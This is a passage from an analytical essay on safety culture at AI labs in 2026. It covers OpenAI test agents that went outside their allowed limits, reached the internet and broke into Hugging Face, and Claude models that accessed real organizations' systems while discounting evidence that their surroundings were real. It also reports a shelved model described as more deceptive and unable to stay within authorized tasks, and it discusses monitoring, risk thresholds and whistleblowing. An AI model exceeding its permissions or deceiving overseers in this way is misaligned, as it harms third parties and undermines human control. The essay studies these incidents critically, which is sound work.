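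The published accounts don't establish how staff reached their decisions. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, complains that OpenAI's report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Vaughan relied on that kind of evidence. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough outside inquiry would require interviewing staff.

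OpenAI writes in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In a shorter account published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it writes "should have" instead, conceding that someone made a mistake.

The most promising new rule requires responders to pause the activity for the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Had this rule applied in June, and had the system rated the alert that severe, the on-call staff would have had to justify continuing rather than stopping. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be somewhat generous, because the company improved its monitoring of this sort of behavior after it knew what to look for.

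### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted other companies to check their own tests. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. On September 9, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gave a fuller account and added a fourth case. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. The company judged their behavior misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

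A group has to notice a warning before it can come to treat it as normal, and as far as these accounts go, nobody at Anthropic had seen an earlier warning and accepted it. The company found the first three cases by searching old records, and its search initially missed the fourth. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the first search covered 141,000 transcripts and that Anthropic then widened it to 481 million without finding any more cases.

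An organization can get used to not checking for danger. Anthropic writes that the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, "as is standard" for such tests. Switching off a safeguard to measure a dangerous ability is sensible if the test environment is sealed. But once this is standard practice, testers may stop checking the environment each time. It is unclear whether this happened at Anthropic, especially since another organization supplied the environment that contained the mistake.

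Outsiders may learn more about this case than about OpenAI's. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR can also talk to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. It could ask them whether anyone had seen something similar before and thought it was fine, which is the most important question here.

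### Robinson's case against trial and error

In October 2026 David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had helped write the company's Preparedness Framework and, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. But he wrote that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws", as quoted in People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*.

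Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, watching for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He argued that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). The failures get bigger as the systems become more capable, he wrote. He told NPR that the approach had worked well for chatbots, but that agents that act in the world need much more rigor, according to WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026).

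He traced the practice to the temperament of people who have succeeded through extreme confidence. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes him describing a safety approach that begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He wanted AI companies to borrow from nuclear power plants and airports, where several layers of protection keep one person's error from causing a disaster. He also thought that before building more capable models, the companies needed new science to ensure those models make safe choices when no one is watching.

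OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It also mentioned closer work with outside evaluators and better real-time monitoring. The pauses are real, and the company has lost time and money because of them. But Robinson complained that OpenAI waits for something to go wrong before it becomes careful enough, and a pause in August in response to an intrusion in July doesn't refute that.

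Robinson's contrast between culture and rules is less sharp than it appears, because layers of protection are largely a matter of rules and engineering, and he told NPR that government could make them an expectation. OpenAI's technical report also calls for several overlapping, independent controls, so he and OpenAI mostly agree on this point.

The Challenger disaster is a warning about layered safeguards, the remedy they share. The shuttle's booster joint had a second O-ring so that one failure wouldn't be fatal, but belief in that backup made it easier to tolerate damage to the first ring. NASA was also very different from a startup that rushes from launch to launch without paperwork. Robinson's layers can work only if someone treats the failure of one layer as an emergency even when the next one holds.

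### How hindsight distorts the warnings

Accounts of drift are easy to write after an accident, when everyone knows which warnings were real. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them an outcome. Different groups were given different outcomes, and each group tended to think its own had been more likely all along. Readers of OpenAI's timeline also know the outcome, so the alarm of June 27 stands out because of what happened in July. We can't tell from the published accounts how many similar alarms came to nothing.

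Vaughan took this problem seriously and tried to reconstruct what engineers knew at each point and how it looked to them, which is partly why she was more sympathetic to them than the commission had been. An AI company could do something similar by giving experienced responders a mixture of old alerts, without saying which had preceded an incident, and asking which tests they would have stopped. If most would have let the June test continue, the staff on call were probably unlucky or their training was at fault, but OpenAI has more to explain if most would have stopped it.

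Hindsight is less of a problem when a rule existed beforehand. An investigator doesn't need to know about the later break-in to see that agents without permission to use the internet were using it.

### Deviance from what?

The idea of normalization applies when people have departed from an earlier normal state. The shuttle had a fairly clear one, since its design allowed no erosion of the rings. AI developers often have no comparable baseline. There is no agreed figure for how often a new model should cheat in training, and OpenAI points out that agents can behave in novel ways that don't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. If the staff had never seen agents cooperate through a message board, they may not have known whether it was alarming or just odd.

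This objection has some force, but less than it might seem. The shuttle was also a new kind of machine, and part of the problem was that its engineers expected surprises on every flight, so one more didn't stand out. AI companies also have some clear baselines. OpenAI had decided that certain agents should work offline and alone, and by late May some were neither offline nor alone. Calling that deviance is reasonable, but the term fits less well where a company never had an expectation.

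A developer could avoid this problem by writing down before each test what its staff expect to see and what would make them stop. These expectations will often be wrong, and staff can revise them between tests. But each revision leaves a record, so someone can later compare the tenth version with the first.

### Learning from small failures

Defenders of iterative deployment can reply to Robinson that small failures prevent large ones. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued more generally in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that people can't foresee every danger, so they become safer largely by trying things and correcting their mistakes. In his view, a society that forbids any risky trial also gives up the knowledge it would have gained. A company that withheld its models until it was certain of them might learn about their faults all at once.

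Events in the summer of 2026 give this argument some support. OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion a "warning shot", paused some of its training, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of safety. A competitor's admission of an incident led Anthropic to find incidents of its own that it had missed for some time. The failure that prompted all of this did no harm, by OpenAI's account, to its customers' data or products.

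Trial and error works when the errors are small enough to survive and people correct the right thing. NASA had years of small failures with its O-rings and studied them diligently. Its engineers got better at predicting the damage, which made them more willing to fly. The frequency and severity of the damage would have been a better guide to the risk than how well the engineers could explain it.

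By that standard, OpenAI's response in early July showed poor learning. Within two days, responders had competently found and closed the routes the agents used to take control of a service. But the agents still had the same impossible tasks and were just as ready to go out of bounds to solve them. They were back on the internet about a day after testing resumed.

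## When declaring a danger is costly to those who judge it

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody needed to debate whether they could do harm. Usually, though, a company has to judge a danger before anything has gone wrong, using inconclusive test results, and its own rules can give the people judging a reason to prefer one answer. If a safety framework requires a pause when a model crosses a capability threshold, whoever announces the crossing also stops their colleagues' work, and a stricter rule gives them more reason not to announce it.

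### How sure an evaluator has to be

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a probability *p* that a model has crossed a threshold. If she says it has and she is wrong, the false alarm costs *c*. If she says it hasn't and she is wrong, the miss costs *m*. Her expected loss is (1 − *p*)*c* if she declares a crossing and *pm* if she doesn't. Declaring is therefore the better choice when

*p* > *c*/(*c* + *m*).

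When a miss is far worse than a false alarm, this cutoff is low. People leave a building over a smell of gas even though it is probably nothing.

The cutoff also depends on whose costs she counts. Say a needless pause costs society $100 million. The company that pauses loses $1.1 billion, but most of that goes to competitors whose models its customers use instead. A miss does $9.9 billion of damage, of which the company would pay $1.1 billion.

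| Costs the evaluator counts | False alarm (*c*) | Miss (*m*) | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society's costs for both | $0.1 billion | $9.9 billion | 1% |
| Her company's cost for a false alarm, society's for a miss | $1.1 billion | $9.9 billion | 10% |
| Her company's costs for both | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | 50% |

If the probability of danger is 5%, society would want the evaluator to declare it. She would keep quiet if she cared only about her company, but also if she cared about every victim and counted the company's losses in full.

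The numbers are invented, and the formula assumes a correct alarm costs nothing. In practice, a pause costs the company just as much when the danger is real. An evaluator who accounts for this should declare a danger only when *p* is greater than *c*/*m*. With the costs in the last row, she would never have a reason to declare one.

Few evaluators do this calculation, and none personally loses a billion dollars. But the cutoff depends only on the ratio between the penalty for a needless delay and the penalty for a missed danger, so small social penalties can move it as far as large financial ones. If an evaluator cared only about blame, and colleagues would blame her twice as much for a needless delay as for a missed danger, her cutoff would be two-thirds. That asymmetry seems plausible because everyone notices a delay immediately, while a missed danger may take years to come to light, and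 by then few people may remember who ran the test.

A high cutoff isn't always a sign of bias. If a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model, holding this one back prevents less harm. If nine-tenths of the damage would happen anyway, *m* falls to $990 million, and even society's cutoff rises from 1% to about 9%. This argument is sound if the assumption about the competitor is right, but the people who make it have an incentive to believe that their competitors are reckless.

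### Small adjustments in a row

Several people usually review a risk estimate before anyone acts on it. Suppose a tester puts the probability at 12%, the company's cutoff is 10%, and five people review the figure in turn. Each thinks the previous person was a little too pessimistic and lowers the figure by a tenth of its value. The estimate falls to 10.8%, then to 9.7%, which is below the cutoff. It reaches the board at 7.1%, although no reviewer lowered it by more than 1.2 percentage points.

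The reviewers' adjustments add up because all five work for the same company and would find the same answer convenient. If some were inclined to raise the figure and others to lower it, their adjustments would mostly cancel out. An easy precaution is to have each reviewer adjust the tester's original figure independently, then take the median. With the same bias, the median would be 10.8%, which would trigger the alarm. The final report could also include the tester's original figure so the board can see how much it changed.

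### Crime figures and law school rankings

The psychologist Donald Campbell described a more general version of the problem in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). His claim, now called Campbell's law, is that the more a number is used to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples came from Washington, D.C., where police under political pressure to reduce crime recorded offenses as less serious than they were. A theft counted as serious if the goods were worth at least $50, and officers could easily value used goods just below that.

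*Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, draws on interviews at American law schools to describe how they reacted to the annual rankings in *U.S. News & World Report*. Some schools placed applicants with low test scores in part-time programs, because the magazine counted only full-time students' scores. Some gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs, which raised the employment rate. Others pressed professors to take their leave in spring, because the magazine counted teachers in the fall. Many administrators thought the rankings were a poor measure of a law school, but deans couldn't ignore them because applicants and alumni followed them.

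Much of this broke no rule, and a company could lower a danger score just as innocently. Anthropic reported a possible example in October 2024, after reviewing its first year under its own policy. Some of its tests for dangerous abilities had left out basic techniques that improve a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. Omitting them tends to lower the score, which is convenient for the company.

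Haste could explain the lapse as well as pressure could. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself and thought it probably hadn't underestimated its models by much. It also admitted finishing one round of tests three days late because its teams were trying to get better performance out of the model, which suggests they wanted an accurate result. The company then extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that testers wouldn't have to rush.

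The comparison with law schools is imperfect because an AI company writes its own thresholds and can change them, while a school can't rewrite the magazine's formula.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic based its promise to pause on a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. It described ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later.

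According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0, in October 2024, made the exception much broader, so that it applied if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case Anthropic would also invest in making the case for government action.

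The policy had its biggest test in May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models by then passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models tend to be available by the time such a study ends. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution.

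That same month, version 2.2 narrowed the security half of ASL-3, which no longer required Anthropic to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. A critic could say that Anthropic weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the policy, thought protecting models from skilled employees with authorized access would have been unrealistic in the time available.

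By early 2026, Anthropic was having trouble judging whether its models had crossed another threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own aims. On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

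Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced this threshold with a higher one, a model that can compress two years of AI progress into one. The timing looks suspicious, although Karnofsky had started pushing for the rewrite a year earlier. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, said many staff had been able to read drafts much like the final version for at least three months.

Version 3.0 also dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards already in place, but most of the stronger ones became recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow alone. In exchange, it introduced public Risk Reports and a public Frontier Safety Roadmap. The reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models and explain why the company is going ahead. The roadmap lists nonbinding safety goals that Anthropic intends to reach and will publicly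 grade itself on. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

GovAI notes that the new version of Anthropic's policy no longer mentions cyber operations, which the old version had listed only as a subject under assessment. Anthropic gave no reason, and GovAI guesses that the company had come to think such risks were unlikely to be catastrophic. Five months later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organizations.

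### Karnofsky's account of the pressure

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. He published a long personal explanation of the change on the day version 3.0 came out.

People at Anthropic generally understood the old policy to mean that the next levels would require protection against theft by state-backed hackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would need those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Declaring that a model needed the next level could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, and he thought it would have done the public little good.

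He described "enormous" pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that Anthropic's protections were on track. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure and wished it weren't there.

Both parts of this testimony serve his interests, since the pressure he describes justifies a change he had spent a year promoting, and the clean record he reports protects his employer. But insiders seldom volunteer that their company's risk assessments were vulnerable to this kind of distortion, and his description closely matches the formula's prediction when *c* is very large.

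His assurance about the results is harder to rely on. When the evidence is ambiguous, a reasonable person could answer either way, so a slightly biased answer would still look reasonable. Finding out whether the pressure had any effect would require examining many close calls together to see whether nearly all went the company's way.

### How the policy changed the work

Karnofsky also credits the policy for Anthropic's progress against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. To meet ASL-3, the company built classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material about weapons. Karnofsky believes the company's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without something like the policy.

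Inventing the classifiers was only part of the job. Engineers also had to build them into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked, decided who should get an exemption, and made sure that partners selling Claude on other platforms used the same protections. Most of these people had different bosses and more urgent things to do, and they didn't all agree about what was dangerous.

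According to Karnofsky, the policy got staff to cooperate mainly by creating common knowledge. Everybody knew leadership had publicly committed to the goal, and knew that everybody else knew it too. A manager who got in the way could expect an argument and perhaps a complaint to someone senior. Karnofsky thought the prospect of public embarrassment, annoyed leaders and a poor performance review could motivate staff strongly even without the threat of a pause. A public report on the safeguards had a similar effect. When someone proposed weakening a protection, colleagues would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

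These are all social incentives, or close to it, and here they favored safety. Karnofsky wasn't sure that jailbreaks deserved so much of the company's effort, but he thought the effort proved that a policy could get a company to do something difficult.

Anthropic declared that a model needed ASL-3 without firm evidence of danger. That declaration committed the company to work it could finish at what it calls reasonable cost. Declaring that a model needed ASL-4 might have stopped the company for years, and the same people felt great pressure not to do so. This is only one company, and the evidence at the two levels also differed, but the contrast suggests that people judge more honestly when they can manage the consequences.

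Karnofsky similarly argued that a company needs ambitious but achievable goals to motivate people. He wrote that a runner will probably finish a 5K faster by trying for a personal record than by trying for the world record. At ASL-4, the choice seemed to be between long shots that would probably waste effort and gradual improvements made in the hope that the deadline wouldn't arrive soon.

### The dispute over the abandoned pause

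Removing the penalty for bad news makes it easier to report, but the reports then lead to less action. Anthropic can now write in a Risk Report that a danger is high without having to stop work. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the old promise to stop was achieving.

Critics think Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy was achieving a lot. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that other people had relied on. In an earlier online exchange, a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the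 company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens.

Hubinger maintains that he only meant the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that the company could never change them. The document did allow for revisions. But Thomas, who thinks version 3.0 is better than its predecessors, concedes that many employees, including himself, made the commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgment. He thinks the impression of firmness helped Anthropic recruit people who worried about AI, though less than the company's earlier talk of not pushing AI capabilities forward.

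Karnofsky had complained that people treated any loosening of the policy as dishonorable. Mowshowitz also objects that this reaction was the only thing stopping the company from breaking its word, and that the rewrite removed that pressure. He doubts that missing a goal on a roadmap will embarrass anyone nearly as much. If he is right, Karnofsky's preferred incentive depends on outsiders being as unforgiving as they were in the reaction Karnofsky complained about.

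Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on public reporting but worried about what he called "frog-boiling". A fixed threshold forces a company to notice when it has been crossed. Without one, the danger can rise a little with every model and never set off an alarm, much as it did with the shuttle's O-rings.

Even some of the harshest critics don't think Anthropic should have kept the old policy. Habryka called it unworkable and thought abandoning it was right, but he wanted the company to face consequences for having made the promise.

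### GovAI's mixed verdict

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund assessed the rewrite for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, though the views are their own. They disliked the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. In their view, Anthropic could have honored the promise and fallen behind, or kept it on paper and used the exception when the time came. The second option would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little to the existing danger, even when they added a lot. They preferred Anthropic's choice to drop the promise openly and explain why.

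They had never thought a pause was likely, so they saw less to lose than other critics did. But they think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report in which a company admits high risk while defending a release won't provoke the same reaction. They expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks.

GovAI also objects that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports, which require outside review only in narrow circumstances. The company could easily have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys its most capable models. Other developers might copy the weaker commitments without adding the reports. Williams and Freund conclude that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy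 and how its competitors respond.

The temptation to deny that a model is dangerous hasn't entirely gone away. Anthropic no longer has to pause if it finds such a danger, so it has less reason to deny it. But it can still justify going ahead by comparing its models with everyone else's, and the people who make that comparison will usually know which answer their colleagues want.

### Costly decisions that went the other way

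Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he didn't believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI gave him some reason to reconsider that August, when it stopped internal work on Astra after concluding only that the model might be Critical. This suggests a low cutoff for stopping.

For two weeks, OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it planned to release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the stricter security caused significant costs and delays to research. New monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

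A second pause followed on September 20, after a research model in training got around the network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. On September 28, during the pause, news broke that it had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. The model had fallen short in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks, according to Reuters' "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026).

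A simple version of the theory, in which people never declare a danger that will cost their company money, is clearly false. The formula can accommodate the August pause, because the Hugging Face break-in had changed both *m* and *c*. A second attack would have been disastrous for OpenAI's reputation, which raised *m*, and few people would have mocked the company for being too careful after such a scandal, which lowered the social part of *c*. But someone who can adjust *c* and *m* after the fact can explain any decision, so a proper test would require estimating them beforehand.

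The shelved model is the best evidence against the theory, because OpenAI acted on test results and its researchers' objections before releasing it. But strong demand for its existing model limited what OpenAI gave up by holding back the next one. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI had already launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, and that demand was so high that the company had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save computing power. Siddiqui also mentions resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers, which would have made a careless release more embarrassing.

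Anthropic delayed a model too, nine months after it dropped its promise to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay weakens the claim that only a binding promise could make Anthropic stop, but the promise may still have been useful, because a company that chooses when to pause can choose a convenient time.

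Some people were already suspicious in September, when an essay by Amodei first called for the industry to slow down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the view that the essay was a "marketing ploy" ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, though he takes Amodei at his word. The listing raised $81 billion on November 19. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days later, too late for the announcement to help sell those shares.

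Caution can also help a company recruit, which partly offsets the disadvantages. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. He thinks the effect is usually good anyway. But caution attracts recruits only when they can see it, as with a published delay. An evaluator who quietly decides that a borderline result is too worrying to pass may get nothing in return except awkwardness with colleagues.

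## Why researchers stay silent and what makes them speak or leave

An evaluator may keep her doubts to herself if she expects that raising them will only cause awkwardness. Others speak up without effect. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees reportedly told executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to OpenAI in October 2026, citing The New York Times, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). If the account is right, at least two people took the problem early to someone who could act, but nobody outside the company knows how many others noticed it and kept quiet.

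### Voice, exit and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman described the basic choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with an organization can leave it, which he called exit, or use voice, which here means raising a concern or objection with people who could act on it. Loyalty, or attachment to the organization, makes people slower to leave, which gives complaints more time to work.

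Hirschman saw that exit can weaken voice. The parents who care most about education are often the first to move their children, so the school loses the people who would have complained most persistently. But he also thought complaints carry more weight when the listener knows the person could leave. An AI company therefore has most reason to listen to a researcher whom its competitors want to hire, unless she is so attached to the company that nobody believes she would leave.

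### What people expect to happen if they speak

Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations at Harvard, uses the term "psychological safety" for a team's shared belief that its members can take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake or asking a naive question. In the 1990s she studied drug errors in eight hospital units, where the highest reported rate was about ten times the lowest. She expected the better-led units to have fewer errors, but they reported more. A researcher who didn't know the error rates then visited the units, and the ones he judged most open about mistakes tended to have the highest rates. Edmondson concluded that nurses in the well-led units were probably just more willing to report errors.

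Eight units is a small sample, and no one knew how many errors the nurses had really made. But the finding should worry anyone who judges an AI company by how few concerns its staff raise. A quarterly report to the board that lists no concerns could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody dared to report any. If the number jumps after a new manager arrives, it may be because she is doing a good job of making staff feel safe to speak up.

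*Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), by James Detert and Edmondson, used interviews at a large company and surveys of other working people to examine what people believe about speaking up. Five beliefs were common: criticizing a project would offend the boss who had created it, employees needed solid data or a solution before they raised a problem, they shouldn't go over their boss's head, they shouldn't embarrass a boss in front of others, and speaking up was bad for their careers. People rarely tested these beliefs, and many seemed to have learned them long before they met their current manager. The beliefs helped predict who kept quiet even after the researchers allowed for other known influences.

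The belief that people need solid data before speaking up is especially troublesome in AI safety, because tests for dangerous abilities often give ambiguous results. A tester who waits for solid data may stay silent until the danger is obvious. Anyone who objects on a release panel also has to ignore several of these beliefs at once.

People also misjudge one another. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately doubt something, but each thinks the others believe it. After a confusing lecture, for example, the teacher asks for questions and nobody raises a hand. Each student knows she is silent out of embarrassment but assumes the others are silent because they understood.

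In 1993 the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported that Princeton students felt less comfortable with campus drinking than they thought the average student did. In a later experiment, some first-year students discussed this misunderstanding in groups, while others discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol. Months afterwards, those who had discussed the misunderstanding reported drinking less than the others.

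A release panel could check for pluralistic ignorance with little effort. Before anyone speaks, each member would write down how likely they think it is that the model has crossed a threshold, and someone would read out the figures without names. A member who thought she was the only one worried might learn that half of the others had written a similar number.

### What reporting policies leave out

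The leading AI companies say they forbid retaliation and have internal channels for raising concerns. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, interviewed current and former staff and found that many didn't know, understand or trust these channels. One person felt uncomfortable even asking how the procedure worked. Another expected subtle, indirect consequences for using it and thought dismissal less likely.

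A few remarks published by a group that campaigns for whistleblowers can't show how common such worries are. AIWI and Coventry University have since begun an anonymous survey of laboratory staff about barriers to speaking up, which should give a better idea.

Subtle consequences are hard to prohibit. In answers to a 2025 questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said the retaliation its policy banned included harassment and exclusion from meetings, as well as dismissal, demotion and pay cuts. xAI's list left out harassment and exclusion. xAI also said that it didn't allow anonymous reports and that management had to approve any investigation before it started. OpenAI allowed anonymous reports, and its investigators could act without permission, even when a complaint concerned senior managers. Neither company set a deadline for responding.

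Even OpenAI's longer list doesn't cover a colleague who stops coming by to chat, or a manager who sincerely thinks someone else would suit the next exciting project better. The person who raised the concern may never know whether raising it was the reason.

Other weaknesses are easier to fix. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that staff could go to a board member or an outside party instead. The company has since updated its policy, after Anthropic took similar steps, according to The Information. But when AIWI asked companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one company, which AIWI hasn't named, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

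California's SB 53 gives some employees firmer protection. It bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against these employees for reporting a reasonable belief that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who is above them or has the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give employees who use it monthly updates on their reports.

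SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models may not qualify. According to Transformer, SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, defined employees more broadly and set a lower threshold for what they could disclose. A risk counts as catastrophic under SB 53 only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Someone who has seen one odd line in a log will find it hard to be confident that the risk is that large. Older laws protect people who report ordinary lawbreaking, but a dangerous decision may be legal.

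Employees have reason to worry about retaliation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, across 15 industries and dating from 1978 to 2020. Whistleblowers suffered retaliation in 57% to 67% of the cases and damage to their career prospects in 43% to 57%. The ranges reflect cases where the facts were unclear. Four whistleblowers received death threats. At least 87% seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons.

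Half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside the organization, but more than 80% made their last one to an outsider. This suggests that many insiders go public only after nobody inside has fixed the problem.

These figures probably exaggerate the danger of an ordinary complaint, because an employee whose manager quietly fixes the reported problem doesn't end up on a list of famous whistleblowers. But the sample also leaves out everyone who saw wrongdoing and decided that reporting it was too risky, and some of them may have been right. Beri and Baker acknowledge both problems and tried to reduce the second by collecting what they could about colleagues who had stayed silent.

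One proposal is to pay AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty, perhaps the 10% to 30% that US financial regulators pay. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so the reward would be at most $300,000 per violation. A researcher with shares in a leading AI company could easily have more than that to lose, so such rewards would require much larger fines.

### OpenAI's exit terms

Until 2024, OpenAI also made departing staff choose between signing an aggressive non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticizing the company, and risking the loss of shares they had already earned, according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*. After Vox revealed the terms that May, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by them and that OpenAI had removed them from its recent exit documents.

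These terms could silence people even if OpenAI never enforced them. Staff who watched colleagues leave without complaint could easily conclude that those colleagues had left happily. An employee with concerns would then think fewer of her coworkers shared them than actually did.

Daniel Kokotajlo gave up his equity so that he could criticize OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former AI workers asked companies to drop non-disparagement agreements, allow open criticism, and support anonymous reports to regulators and the public.

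A year later, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it used non-disparagement terms only in specific cases where both sides had agreed not to criticize each other. Its confidentiality agreements could still restrict public statements, but they exempted reports to regulators.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. All three had posted about the dangers of AI in the previous month. On September 11, Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

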